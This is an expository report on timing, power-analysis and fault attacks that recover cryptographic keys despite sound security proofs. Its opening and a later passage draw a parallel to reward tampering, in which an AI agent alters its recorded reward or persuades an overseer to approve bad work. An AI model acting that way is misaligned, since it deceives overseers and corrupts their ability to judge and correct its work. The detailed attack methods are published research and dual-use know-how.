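# Side-Channel and Fault Attacks Outside a Security Proof's Model, and the Parallel with Reward Tampering in AI

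## What a security proof covers and what it leaves out

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping data secret and for showing who produced it. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have backed many of these methods with security proofs, which are mathematical arguments that an attacker with certain stated powers cannot break the method. A side-channel attack bypasses such a proof by using information that a device or program gives off beyond its specified output, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. In a fault attack, the attacker makes the device compute incorrectly and learns from the wrong result. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used both kinds of attack to break schemes whose underlying mathematics remained sound. AI researchers face a similar problem, which they call reward tampering, in which an AI system trained or judged by a score may be able to alter the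 score, or the equipment that produces it, instead of doing better work.

A scheme can be broken even when its security proof is correct. Digital signatures are a good example because the proof is short.

### The forgery game

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a public key, which anyone may have, and a matching secret key, which the signer keeps. Signing turns a message and the secret key into a signature. Verification uses the public key to accept or reject a signature on a given message.

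Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people had called signature schemes "secure" without specifying the attack, so nobody should be surprised when an unforeseen attack broke one. Their definition amounts to a game in which the attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The attacker wins by producing a message and a signature that verification accepts, provided the signer never signed that message during the game.

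These rules favor the attacker. Few signers will sign whatever a stranger gives them, though Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a notary public more or less does. The forged message can also be gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues ranked an attacker's possible goals, from recovering the secret key down to forging a signature on a single message the attacker did not choose, and they built a scheme that withstands even this easiest kind of forgery. Since a guess can succeed by luck, the attacker's chance of winning only has to be negligible, not zero.

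### From a forger to a solver

Nobody knows how to prove outright that no forger exists, so cryptographers use a reduction to prove a conditional result. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes a reduction as a "wrapper" of extra code that turns any program that breaks the scheme into one that breaks the underlying primitive, the basic building block of the scheme. Anyone who believes the primitive is sound must then believe that the scheme is too.

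The primitive in this example is the RSA function. The signer multiplies two large primes to get a number N and picks exponents e and d such that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by N, gives back the original number. The public key is N and e, so anyone can compute x^e mod N, but d stays secret. The hardness assumption is that, given a random y, finding the x for which x^e mod N equals y is infeasible without d.

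Signing a message by raising it to the power d is insecure, because an attacker can choose a signature first and then compute the message it fits. With the toy values N = 33 and e = 3, the attacker picks 2, cubes it, and has a valid signature on the message 8 without using d. The full-domain-hash scheme prevents this attack. The signer first applies a public hash function H, which scrambles the message M into a number in the range of the RSA function, and then computes the signature H(M)^d mod N. The verifier raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result equals H(M).

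The proof treats H as a random oracle, a public function that returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Real hash functions are short, fixed programs, so the theorem holds only for the idealized version. Replacing the oracle with a real hash function is a heuristic step, as Bellare and Rogaway (1993) stressed in *Random Oracles are Practical*.

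Suppose we have a forger, a program that wins the game with probability ε. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, turn the forger into a program that inverts RSA as follows.

1. The inverter receives N, e and a random target y. It runs the forger on N and e, as if these were the public key of a real signer, and plays the parts of both the signer and the hash function.
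2. Before starting, it picks at random one position j in the sequence of hash values that the forger will request.
3. For every request except the j-th, it chooses a random r and answers with r^e mod N. The answer looks random, as a hash value should. And r is exactly the right signature on that message, so the inverter can supply it if the forger asks.
4. For the j-th request it answers with y.
5. If the forger ends by forging a signature x on the j-th message, then x^e mod N equals y, and x is the solution to the RSA problem.

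The inverter cannot sign the j-th message, so if the forger asks for that signature, the guess was wrong and the run is wasted. If the forger may request q_sig signatures and q_hash hash values, the guess is right about once in q_sig + q_hash tries. The theorem therefore bounds the forger's chance of success only by (q_sig + q_hash) times the best chance anyone has of inverting RSA in roughly the same time. Bellare and Rogaway calculate that with 2^30 signatures, 2^60 hash values and an inversion chance of 2^-61, the bound is about one half, which is useless. They therefore designed a second scheme, PSS, which mixes a random seed into each hash and bounds the forger's chance by little more than the chance of inverting RSA. They estimated in 1996 that full-domain hash needed a 3447-bit N to match the guarantee that PSS gave with 1024 bits.

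A proof assistant can check the logic of a security proof line by line, which leaves little room for doubt about it. Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to check two versions of the full-domain-hash proof, the original argument and a tighter one by Coron. But people still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), writes that machine-checked proofs remain very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert. In 1999, Bellare made the related point that the central step in provable security is probably choosing the model and definition, which involves no proof.

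### The modeled interface

The modeled interface consists only of the inputs, outputs and queries that a proof allows the attacker. In the forgery game, these are the public key, the hash values and the signatures on messages the attacker chooses.

In *Authentication without Elision*, Rogaway and Stegers (2009) write a security definition for mutual authentication, in which two parties confirm each other's identity, as about thirty lines of pseudocode. The attacker is a procedure that can call three others, which send a message to a party, look up a public key, or corrupt a party and reveal its secrets. No procedure returns how long a party took to answer.

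The 1996 definition of forgery uses time only to limit the forger's steps, and the time spent answering its signing queries counts against that limit. The forger never receives a timing measurement, and the reduction depends on this. The inverter makes its signatures by choosing r and raising it to the public exponent e, whereas a real signer raises H(M) to the secret exponent d. The two look the same through the modeled interface, but their timing may differ. A forger that works by timing the signer could learn something about d from a real device, but it would learn nothing from the inverter, which has no d. An inverter built around such a forger would therefore fail, so the theorem, though still true, does not apply to this attack.

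Micali and Reyzin (2004), in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, described the attacker in a conventional proof as seeing a system's inputs and outputs but nothing inside it. They wrote that physical attacks "bypass the impressive barrier of mathematical security", and traced this problem to the abstract notion of computation on which cryptographic theory rested. To address it, they proposed a model with its own axioms, in which computation leaks information.

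### Three ways for a proven scheme to fail

A scheme with a security proof can fail because its hardness assumption is false, because its definition of security permits something harmful, or because the attacker uses a channel that the definition omits. This report covers only the third kind of failure, which is easy to confuse with the other two.

When an assumption behind a security proof turns out to be false, it makes the news. SIKE, a candidate in the US government's search for encryption that would survive quantum computers, fell to an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recalls that case and reports a milder one. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure beneath HAWK, a candidate signature scheme not yet in use, and cut the expected number of operations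 needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI model had broken RSA itself, but Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that they were false. The papers that Anthropic then released did describe a new quantum attack on two recent encryption standards, but it would take far more than 2^1000 operations. OpenAI and Anthropic also have unpublished findings, which prompted the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to quantum-resistant methods. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, understands that these findings do not amount to "cracking" anything either. Bellare notes that if an assumption does fail, the scheme loses its proof but is not necessarily broken.

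Michael Rabin's 1979 signature scheme shows what happens when a definition of security is too weak. The public key is a number n, the product of two large primes, and the signature on a message is one of its square roots modulo n. For an attacker who sees only signatures on messages that somebody else chose, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring n. But as Rabin himself saw, an attacker who can choose the messages can recover the secret primes. The attacker picks a random x, asks for a signature on x^2 mod n, and receives some square root y. Half the time y differs from both x and −x modulo n, and then x + y shares a prime factor with n. For example, if n = 77 and x = 10, the attacker submits 100 mod 77, which is 23, and the signer may return 45. The sum of 10 and 45 is 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77.

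Rabin's definition omitted the chosen message, which is a different kind of omission from leaving out running time, though the border between the two is not perfectly sharp. A chosen message is an ordinary input to the signing algorithm, so a cryptographer can find the weakness with pencil and paper and write a stricter definition over the same inputs and outputs. Running time is not in the description of the algorithm, and two programs can produce identical signatures in quite different times. The many details that theorists strip from a protocol before they analyse it are nearer the border. Rogaway and Stegers counted 61 optional or merely recommended behaviours in the specification of TLS 1.2, a protocol that protects web traffic, and claimed in 2009 that nobody had ever proved the whole of it secure.

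Security can also fail through mishaps, and Bellare lists buggy software, lost passwords and dishonest insiders. If the software has a bug, the program that runs is not the scheme in the proof. A timing attack requires none of these mishaps and can work even when the code returns the correct signature every time.

In the same article, Bellare lists three kinds of attack that lie outside the usual models: timing attacks, differential power analysis, which recovers keys from power measurements, and differential fault analysis, which recovers them from computing errors. Some proven schemes fall to these attacks and others don't, and the proof doesn't show which. Goldwasser and colleagues had already stated this limit in 1988. They believed the attack they considered was the most powerful one open to an enemy "restricted to using the signature scheme in a natural manner". That restriction presumably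 excludes timing the signer or heating the chip until it makes errors.

### Channels that nobody designed

The worry is older than provable security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can encode data in the bill for its services. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read a message by watching how fast the system runs. Lampson called paths like this last one, which nobody intended to carry information, "covert channels". Such a channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but with suitable coding it can carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

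The defender faces much the same difficulty with Lampson's program, which leaks on purpose, as with a signing device that leaks by accident. Blocking every channel requires listing them all first, and Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to do that for a system of even moderate complexity. He was still fairly hopeful, because the supervising software could slow the program down or generate spurious disk traffic so that the load on the system revealed only what the customer allowed. If that used too many resources, the customer could settle for a limit on how much leaked.

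Reward tampering occurs in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. In a board game, the rules can supply the reward. For work that is harder to score, such as writing an essay, the reward often comes from an overseer, which can be a person, a program or another AI model that judges what the agent did. The overseer's verdict goes into a record, which the training program reads.

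The designers of such a system have in mind a channel in which the agent sends work to the overseer and the overseer returns a verdict. An agent that persuades the overseer to approve bad work causes a failure inside this channel, much as Rabin's attacker got the secret out of the signer by asking for signatures. If the agent instead changes the recorded verdict, the failure is outside the channel, and a wiser overseer would not prevent it, because the agent does not need anyone to approve bad work. Researchers later formalized this distinction.

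## 1995–1999: Keys recovered from running time and power use

In December 1995 Paul Kocher, a 22-year-old security consultant, warned the cypherpunks cryptography mailing list that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages (Kocher 1995, *Announce*). The attack put at risk RSA, the US government's Digital Signature Standard and some uses of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a public line. Kocher's paper was unfinished, but he released it so that people could start protecting their systems. The browser company Netscape had already awarded him a $1,000 bounty for the finding.

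The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day. Markoff (1995), in *Secure Digital Transactions Just Got a Little Less Secure*, wrote that the basic coding technology still appeared to be secure, but that installing or using it without allowing for the new attack was dangerous. Experts disagreed about how much the attack mattered. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, found it interesting but "not easy to mount". Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, thought it would be harmless in probably 99 percent of cases, but worried about the rest.

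Lampson had described leaks through timing in 1973, but most vendors and many specialists had dismissed such channels as insignificant, according to Cipher's *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security* (1995), a brief in a newsletter for security researchers. Kaliski (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems*, explained that earlier timing attacks recovered only part of a key or needed the time of each step inside the computation, whereas Kocher could recover a whole key from the total time of each operation.

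### Counting squarings and multiplications

To sign a number y, an RSA signer computes y^d mod N. The secret exponent d may be hundreds of digits long, so multiplying by y one step at a time would take far too long. The standard shortcut is square-and-multiply. The signer writes d in binary and works through the digits from the left, starting with y for the leading 1. For each later digit, the signer squares the running result and, if the digit is 1, also multiplies it by y. After every operation, the signer divides by N and keeps the remainder, which keeps the result smaller than N.

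| Exponent | Binary | Running result | Squarings | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 11011 | y, y^2, y^3, y^6, y^12, y^13, y^26, y^27 | 4 | 3 |
| 17 | 10001 | y, y^2, y^4, y^8, y^16, y^17 | 4 | 1 |

If each operation took one unit of time, the exponent 27 would take seven units and 17 would take five. An attacker who timed a run would learn how many 1s the exponent contains, but not where they are. For example, 23, 29 and 30 take four squarings and three multiplications, the same as 27.

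In *Strength of Two Data Encryption Standard Implementations under Timing Attacks*, first presented in 1998, Hevia and Kiwi timed two programs for DES, then the US standard cipher. Both programs took longer when more of the key's 56 bits were 1s, so the running time revealed how many 1s the key had. That number is usually of little use to an attacker, because it gives about 3.95 bits of information about the key and leaves some 52 to guess.

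### Testing a guess about one bit

Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, also found the positions of the 1s. His attack relies on differences in how long multiplications take, which arise because reducing a product to its remainder takes more work for some numbers than for others. A device with a fixed secret exponent therefore takes slightly different times on different messages. The attacker knows the messages, N and the program's design, so they can rerun on another computer any part of the calculation that depends only on exponent bits already found.

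Kocher began with an extreme case in which the multiplication routine is normally very fast but, for a few pairs of numbers, takes longer than an entire normal exponentiation. The attacker knows the first few bits of the exponent and wants the next one. For each message y, the attacker uses the known bits to calculate the running result and checks whether multiplying it by y would be one of the slow cases. If the device ever responds quickly to such a message, it skipped the multiplication, so the bit is 0. If it is always slow on those messages, the bit is probably 1.

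Real variations are much smaller, so the attacker needs statistics. For each recorded message, the attacker predicts how long the next step would take under a guess about the next bit, and subtracts the prediction from the total time. If the guess is correct, the remaining times vary less from message to message, because the subtraction has removed the variation caused by that step. A wrong guess increases the variation, because the predicted times are unrelated to what the device computed.

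Variance, a measure of spread, adds up when the parts are independent, and Kocher found that these times effectively were. If a calculation has 128 steps and each contributes a variance of v, the total times have a variance of 128v, ignoring measurement error. Subtracting the predicted time for a correctly guessed step lowers this to 127v, while subtracting the time for a wrong guess raises it to 129v. With enough messages, the attacker can tell the two apart.

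The attacker then moves on to the next bit, using the same recordings. After one wrong bit, every later prediction is also wrong and no guess reduces the spread any more, so the attacker can usually detect the mistake, go back and try the next-best guess.

Kocher tested this on RSAREF, a free cryptographic toolkit, running under MS-DOS on a 120-MHz Pentium. He timed a million modular multiplications with a 512-bit modulus. They averaged 1,167.8 microseconds, with a standard deviation of about 12 microseconds. A full exponentiation with a 256-bit exponent took about 0.42 seconds. The standard deviation across 5,000 runs was 235 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the total.

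RSAREF handles two exponent bits at a time, so each exponentiation took 128 rounds of the loop. Kocher predicted that with 250 timings, a correct guess about one round would beat an incorrect one about 84 percent of the time. He split his 5,000 measurements into 20 groups of 250 and compared correct and incorrect guesses throughout the exponent. The correct guess won in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or about 88 percent. The attacker needed only about four times as much computation as the victim. The timings were precise, and Kocher noted that larger measurement errors would require more samples. He also described his attacks on the Digital Signature Standard and on faster versions of RSA as still theoretical.

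The exponent in this experiment was a Diffie–Hellman secret, but an RSA signer that uses plain square-and-multiply does the same calculation. In the full-domain-hash scheme, anyone can compute the number H(M) that the signer exponentiates, so an attacker who collects signed messages and their signing times has all the data the test requires. Under the definition of forgery, the attacker receives only a signature for each message sent to the signer, but an attacker who could measure the signer's delay also received timing information.

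In another respect, Kocher's attacker was weaker than the one in the definition, because it could eavesdrop and did not need to choose messages. It repeated the signer's multiplications and compared times, without factoring N or finding a new way to invert the RSA function.

### Why fixed timing was hard, and how blinding works

Kocher warned that the obvious defense, making every operation take the same time, was often difficult. Code written with the same number of steps for every input can still take varying amounts of time, because the compiler rearranges it, some processor instructions take longer on some numbers, and data arrives faster when it is in the cache, a small, fast memory near the processor. Performing the multiplication every time and discarding the result when the bit is 0 is not enough either. The next squaring still starts from a number that depends on the bit, so its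 time carries information about the bit.

The system can also use a timer to hold back each answer until a fixed moment, but this makes every answer as slow as the slowest possible operation. An attacker may still detect when the real work ended, because the machine becomes more responsive or its power use changes. Programmers' later work on the problem produced what they now call constant-time code.

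Random delays are easier to add but don't protect much, because the number of samples an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that number to about ten million, but cryptographers normally want a far larger margin. The delay would also have to average several seconds, which few users would accept.

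Kocher preferred blinding, which lets the time vary but stops the attacker from predicting it. Kaliski credited the idea to Rivest and described the RSA version. Before signing a number x, the signer picks a fresh secret random number r and multiplies x by r^e. The signer then raises the product to the power d as usual. This gives the correct signature multiplied by r, since r^e raised to the power d is r, and the signer divides out r.

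With the toy values N = 33 and e = 3, the secret exponent is 7 and the correct signature on 8 is 2. If the signer picks r = 5, r^e is 125, which is 26 modulo 33. Multiplying 8 by 26 gives 208, which is 10 modulo 33. The signer raises 10 to the seventh power, gets 10 again modulo 33, and divides by 5 to get 2. An attacker who times this run knows that the input was 8, but the device exponentiated 10, and would have exponentiated a different number with another r.

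The attacker can still measure the total time, but without r cannot calculate the running results, and so has no predictions to subtract from it. Kocher noted that an attacker can still estimate from the average time how many 1s the exponent contains, and that a maliciously designed program could leak more even with blinding, so the method "does not provably prevent timing attacks". A signer who wants more protection can also add a random multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to the exponent each time, where p and q are the secret prime factors of N. This changes the exponent's bits but not the signature.

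### Reading one power trace

Measuring power use can give an attacker thousands of numbers per operation, where running time gives only one. Kocher began looking at power use while evaluating smart cards, plastic cards with a small chip that often holds a secret key. In *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher*, conducted by the historian Yost (2023), he recalled buying the cheapest oscilloscope in an electronics store. Its screen was so dim that he could read it only in the dark, but he could see information leaking through the power consumption. He said algorithm designers still often assume that computation happens in "a completely sealed black box that reveals nothing else". He had some experience with electronics, and the assumption felt wrong to him.

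Kocher had not decided whom to tell about the flaw, or when, because it was in hardware that nobody could easily fix. An Australian newspaper forced his decision by publishing part of the story. Kocher (1998) then announced, in a message to the same mailing list titled *Differential Power Analysis*, that his company had attacked a large number of smart cards and found all of them vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) published the full account a year later in a paper also titled *Differential Power Analysis*.

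To measure a card's power use, the attacker puts a small resistor in its power line and records the voltage across it, which shows how much current the chip is drawing. In 1999, equipment that could take 20 million samples a second cost less than $400. The record of one cryptographic operation is called a trace. A one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points.

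In simple power analysis, the attacker reads a single trace more or less by eye. A trace from a typical smart card running DES shows the cipher's 16 rounds as 16 repetitions of a pattern. At higher magnification, the attacker can tell individual instructions apart and see whether the program took a particular branch.

Square-and-multiply is an easy target if squarings and multiplications look different on the trace. For the exponent 27, the device performs a squaring, a multiplication, two squarings, a multiplication, a squaring and a multiplication. Each squaring stands for one binary digit after the leading 1, and the digit is 1 if a multiplication follows it. The attacker reads off 1, 0, 1, 1 and adds the leading 1 to get 11011, which is 27 in binary. The exponents 23, 29 and 30 need the same number of squarings and multiplications, but in a different order. One recording can therefore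 be enough to recover the exponent, while Kocher's timing attack needed hundreds of messages.

Kocher and colleagues considered simple power analysis fairly easy to prevent, mostly by writing programs that never branch on secret values. On some processors, though, the power an instruction draws depends so strongly on the data that even these programs are vulnerable.

### Averaging many traces

Differential power analysis works even when a single power trace shows no visible pattern. A device draws slightly different power when handling a 1 than when handling a 0, even if it always executes the same instructions. The difference may be much smaller than the noise, but averaging over many operations reveals it.

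DES encrypts a 64-bit block in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and the input to each S-box combines six bits of key with six bits of data. An attacker who knows the ciphertexts can therefore work back through part of the last round by guessing only six key bits.

1. The attacker records the power traces of many encryptions under the same key, along with the resulting ciphertexts.
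2. The attacker chooses one S-box in the last round and one data bit that its output affects, and guesses the six key bits that enter the S-box. There are 64 possible guesses.
3. For each ciphertext, the attacker uses the guess to calculate what the data bit was just before the last round. Traces with a predicted 1 go in one pile and traces with a predicted 0 in the other.
4. At every point in time, the attacker averages the traces in each pile and subtracts one average from the other.

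If T_i[j] is the power at moment j in trace i, the last step computes

Δ[j] = (average of T_i[j] over traces with predicted bit 1) − (average of T_i[j] over traces with predicted bit 0).

If the guess is right, every trace is in the correct pile. The piles then differ consistently in the value of that bit, and Δ spikes whenever the chip handles it. Everything unrelated to the bit averages out. If the guess is wrong, the prediction is right only about half the time, so the sorting is close to random and Δ stays nearly flat. In *DES and Differential Power Analysis*, Goubin and Patarin (1999) describe the attacker drawing 64 curves, one per guess, and looking for the one that stands out. Some wrong guesses also produce small spikes because of statistical irregularities in the S-boxes, but the right guess produces the largest ones.

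The attacker guesses the last round's 48 key bits six at a time, one group for each of the eight S-boxes. Each group has 64 possible values, so there are 512 guesses in total, compared with up to 2^48 for a search over all 48 bits together. The attacker can then find the remaining 8 key bits by trying all 256 possibilities.

Kocher and colleagues measured how small a signal the attack can detect. On one smart card, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the normal variation at that point. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of traces. If the normal variation were 160 microamps, the difference between the averages of two groups of 500 traces would have an error of about 10 microamps, so a 40-microamp spike would be easy to see. In their published example with 1,000 traces, the correct key guess produces clear spikes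 with modest noise. With 10,000 traces, the difference in regions unrelated to the bit was less than a tenth the size of the spike. A refined version of the attack found DES keys from most smart cards with fewer than 15 traces. Their company had extracted keys from almost 50 different products, including some that were not smart cards.

No one has proved that DES is secure. Cryptographers treat it as a primitive, and when they prove something about a scheme built on such a cipher, they typically assume that anyone who lacks the key and sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the cipher from a random scrambling of blocks. That assumption does not cover power analysis, in which the attacker also measures the device's power use. The bit that the attacker predicts in the third step is an intermediate value that the device holds briefly in its circuits and never outputs.

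Hevia and Kiwi judged that DES had held up "remarkably well against years of cryptanalysis" and that the best mathematical attacks posed no practical threat. Its real weakness was its short key. Kocher's company helped build a machine that found DES keys by trying them all, on a budget he put at $250,000. Power analysis also works against longer keys. Triple DES applies the cipher three times to make trying every key infeasible, but an attacker using power analysis can recover the key of an outer layer, remove that layer, and start on the next.

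Shielding a chip or adding electrical noise makes the attack harder, but an attacker can often compensate by collecting more traces. Kocher and colleagues therefore concluded that the only reliable solution was to design cryptography for hardware that leaks. A designer would state how much leakage the scheme can survive and of what kind, and reviewers would check that the finished device leaks no more than that. Researchers soon developed masking, which splits a secret into random shares, and began to include leakage in their proofs. Kocher's company patented several defenses. He told Yost that after a lawsuit against Visa and a settlement, chip makers were producing around ten billion licensed chips a year.

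### A web server half a mile away

Power analysis requires access to the device, or at least to its power supply, but timing attacks do not. In 1995, Kocher had listed network systems among those at risk. For several years, however, the common view was that timing attacks threatened only simple devices that an attacker could hold or sit next to. Hevia and Kiwi thought that random network delays might force a remote attacker to take a "prohibitively large number" of measurements. People also expected the many programs running at once on a busy web server to drown out any signal.

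*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that this view was wrong by attacking OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypting web traffic. OpenSSL offered blinding as an option, but the encryption module of the popular Apache web server left it off. Two other libraries, libgcrypt and Cryptlib, had no defense against timing attacks.

Kocher's original test does not work on OpenSSL. For speed, the library calculates separately modulo the two secret primes p and q instead of modulo N, so an attacker who knows neither prime cannot rerun the calculation. But this optimization creates another leak, because the decryption time depends on whether the input is just below or just above one of the primes. OpenSSL's method of taking remainders sometimes needs an extra subtraction. These subtractions become more frequent as the input approaches q from below,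 then suddenly become rare once it passes q. The library also switches between a fast and a slow multiplication routine, which has the opposite effect on the total time. The two effects partly cancel, but one is usually larger, so the decryption time still changes abruptly at q.

Brumley and Boneh used the jump for a binary search. Suppose q is 13, or 1101 in binary, and the attacker knows only that the first bit is 1. The attacker times the decryption of 8 (1000) and 12 (1100). Both are below q, so the times are similar, and the attacker infers that the second bit is 1. Next the attacker compares 12 (1100) with 14 (1110). Because q is between them, the times differ sharply, and the attacker infers that the third bit is 0. The last bit must be 1 because q is odd. For a real key, the attacker needs only the first half of the bits of q, since an algorithm by Don Coppersmith can then compute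 the rest.

A single timing comparison is too noisy to trust, so for every guess Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighboring numbers seven times each. This came to 1,433,600 decryptions for a 1024-bit key and took about two hours. The timing difference was only about 0.05 percent of the total. In the most demanding test, the attacking computer and the Apache server were on the same campus network but in different buildings about half a mile apart, with three routers and several switches between them. Brumley and Boneh estimated that the attack works where network delays vary by less than a millisecond, which is a stricter condition than being connected to the internet. They also recovered keys from another program on the same computer, and from a virtual machine meant to isolate the key.

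When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a random value encrypted with the server's public key. The attacker sent a chosen number instead. The server decrypted it, detected that the result had the wrong format, and eventually replied with an error. The attacker needed to measure only the delay before this reply and never had to see a decrypted message.

The strongest standard definition of security for encryption lets the attacker submit ciphertexts of its choice and receive either the decrypted message or a refusal. Brumley and Boneh's attacker did only what the definition permits, but the delay before each refusal depended on q. A proof about the message format would not have prevented the attack, because the delay arose during the exponentiation, before the server checked the format.

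The attack recovers the factors of N, but it is not an advance in factoring, because the attacker had more than N to work with: access to a server that used q in every decryption. Coppersmith's algorithm needs the leaked half of q to factor N, and an RSA key was no weaker in 2003 than before if nobody could time its decryptions.

Testing a program did not reliably show whether it was vulnerable. When Brumley and Boneh added six instructions that do nothing to their test program, the timing difference for one key bit changed sign, apparently because the code had shifted in memory. A library that looked safe in one build might be easy to attack in the next. With optimization turned off, fewer than 359,000 queries were enough for an attack. Brumley and Boneh also distrusted always performing the extra subtraction, because a compiler might remove a subtraction whose result the program never uses.

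Brumley and Boneh recommended blinding, which reduces speed by 2 to 10 percent. Mozilla's library already used it. OpenSSL turned it on by default from version 0.9.7b, and when they repeated their attack on an Apache server with that version, the attack failed.

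## From 1996: Keys recovered from computing errors

In September 1996, three researchers at Bellcore, an American telecommunications research company, announced that a computing error could reveal a device's secret key. *On the Importance of Checking Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1996) presented the attack as a theoretical model and did not discuss how likely such errors were. The expanded version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), considered several sources of error. A chip or program may have a bug, like the division flaw in Intel's Pentium, or a chip with no bug may occasionally miscalculate. An attacker who holds the device can also cause errors on purpose, for example by disturbing its power supply or overheating it.

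The attack works the same way whatever caused the wrong result. Boneh and colleagues were particularly worried about certificate authorities, which sign the certificates used to verify websites' identities. One miscalculated certificate could expose the authority's key, and the recipient's software would probably report the signature as invalid.

### Why one wrong half exposes a factor

An RSA signer who knows the secret primes p and q usually computes m^d modulo p and modulo q, then combines the two remainders to get m^d mod N, as OpenSSL did in Brumley and Boneh's experiment. This is faster than computing m^d mod N directly. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number below N has a given pair of remainders, so both methods give the same result.

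The numbers are half as long, so each multiplication takes about a quarter of the time. The exponent shrinks too, from d to d mod (p − 1) or d mod (q − 1), which halves the number of multiplications. Each half therefore takes about an eighth as long as the full calculation, and the two together take about a quarter as long.

Take p = 5 and q = 11, so N = 55, with e = 3 and d = 27. The message to sign is m = 7.

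- Modulo 5, the number 7 becomes 2 and the exponent 27 becomes 3. Since 2^3 = 8, the remainder is 3.
- Modulo 11, the exponent becomes 7, and 7^7 leaves the remainder 6.
- The only number below 55 that leaves 3 modulo 5 and 6 modulo 11 is 28, so 28 is the signature. A verifier cubes it and gets 7 modulo 55.

Now suppose that an error in the second calculation produces 7 instead of 6. The device combines 3 and 7 and returns 18. A verifier who cubes 18 modulo 55 gets 2 instead of the message, 7, and rejects the signature. But 18 is still correct modulo 5, so the difference between its cube and the message is a multiple of 5. The attacker computes the greatest common divisor of 2 − 7 and 55 and gets 5, one of the secret primes.

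In general, if s' is a faulty signature that is right modulo one prime and wrong modulo the other, the attacker computes

gcd(s'^e − m, N).

A computer can do this almost instantly, even for numbers hundreds of digits long. The formula is Arjen Lenstra's improvement on the Bellcore attack, which also needed a correct signature on the same message and took the greatest common divisor of N and the difference between the two signatures. In the example, 28 − 18 is 10, which also shares the factor 5 with 55. Lenstra noticed that anyone who knows the message and the public exponent doesn't need the correct signature. The size and number of errors don't matter, as long as they affect only one half of the computation.

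The attack works on full-domain hash because anyone can compute H(M), the number the device signs. The proof does not cover the attack because the signer in the forgery game never makes a mistake. The inverter in the proof could not imitate a faulty signer either, because it makes its signatures without knowing p or q. If it could produce a signature that was correct modulo only one of them, it could already factor N.

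### Schemes that need more errors

Boneh and colleagues also attacked identification protocols, in which a device proves it holds a secret without revealing it. In a simplified version of the Fiat–Shamir protocol, the secret is a number s and the public key is v = s^2 mod N. The device picks a random r and sends r^2. The verifier may then ask for r times s, and checks the reply by squaring it.

Suppose that r is 10 and that, while the device waits for the verifier's request, one bit in its memory flips and turns r into 14. (N is large enough that the squares of 10 and 14 stay below it.) The verifier already has r^2, which is 100. The device now replies with 14s, which gives 196 when squared and divided by v. A verifier who guesses that the flip added 4 can calculate r as (196 − 100 − 16) / 8 = 10, and then divide the reply by 14 to get s. The verifier has few guesses to try, because a single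 flip can only add or subtract a power of two. Each guess gives a candidate for s that the verifier can test against the public key.

The real protocol typically has about ten secrets, and ten faulty runs reveal them all. Schnorr's protocol takes more faulty runs to break. Its reply is r plus a multiple of the secret, so a flipped bit reveals only whether that one bit of r was 0 or 1. The flips occur at random positions, and the attacker needs at least one at every position.

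| Scheme | Faulty results needed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, computed separately modulo p and q | 1 | Anything that affects only one half |
| Fiat–Shamir identification | About 10 | One flipped bit in the stored r |
| RSA, computed modulo N | About 1,000 | One flipped bit in the running result |
| Schnorr identification | About 10,000 | One flipped bit in the stored r |

These estimates assume a 1024-bit modulus and, for identification, a 2^-40 chance that an impostor passes. RSA is the most vulnerable because nearly every implementation used a shortcut that has nothing to do with RSA's security proof.

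### Differential fault analysis of DES

Bellcore stressed in its press release that the attack did not apply to secret-key ciphers such as DES. On October 18, 1996, Adi Shamir, another co-inventor of RSA, replied that it could be extended to almost all of them. In his message, reproduced in *No crypto is safe* (1996), he reported that he and Eli Biham had implemented the attack on a PC and found a DES key from fewer than 200 ciphertexts.

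In differential fault analysis, the device encrypts the same block twice, once correctly and once with a single bit flipped near the end, and the attacker compares the results. Half of the data entering the last round of DES also appears in the ciphertext. If the flip occurred in that half just before the last round, the two ciphertexts show that half's value in each encryption and how the round's outputs differed.

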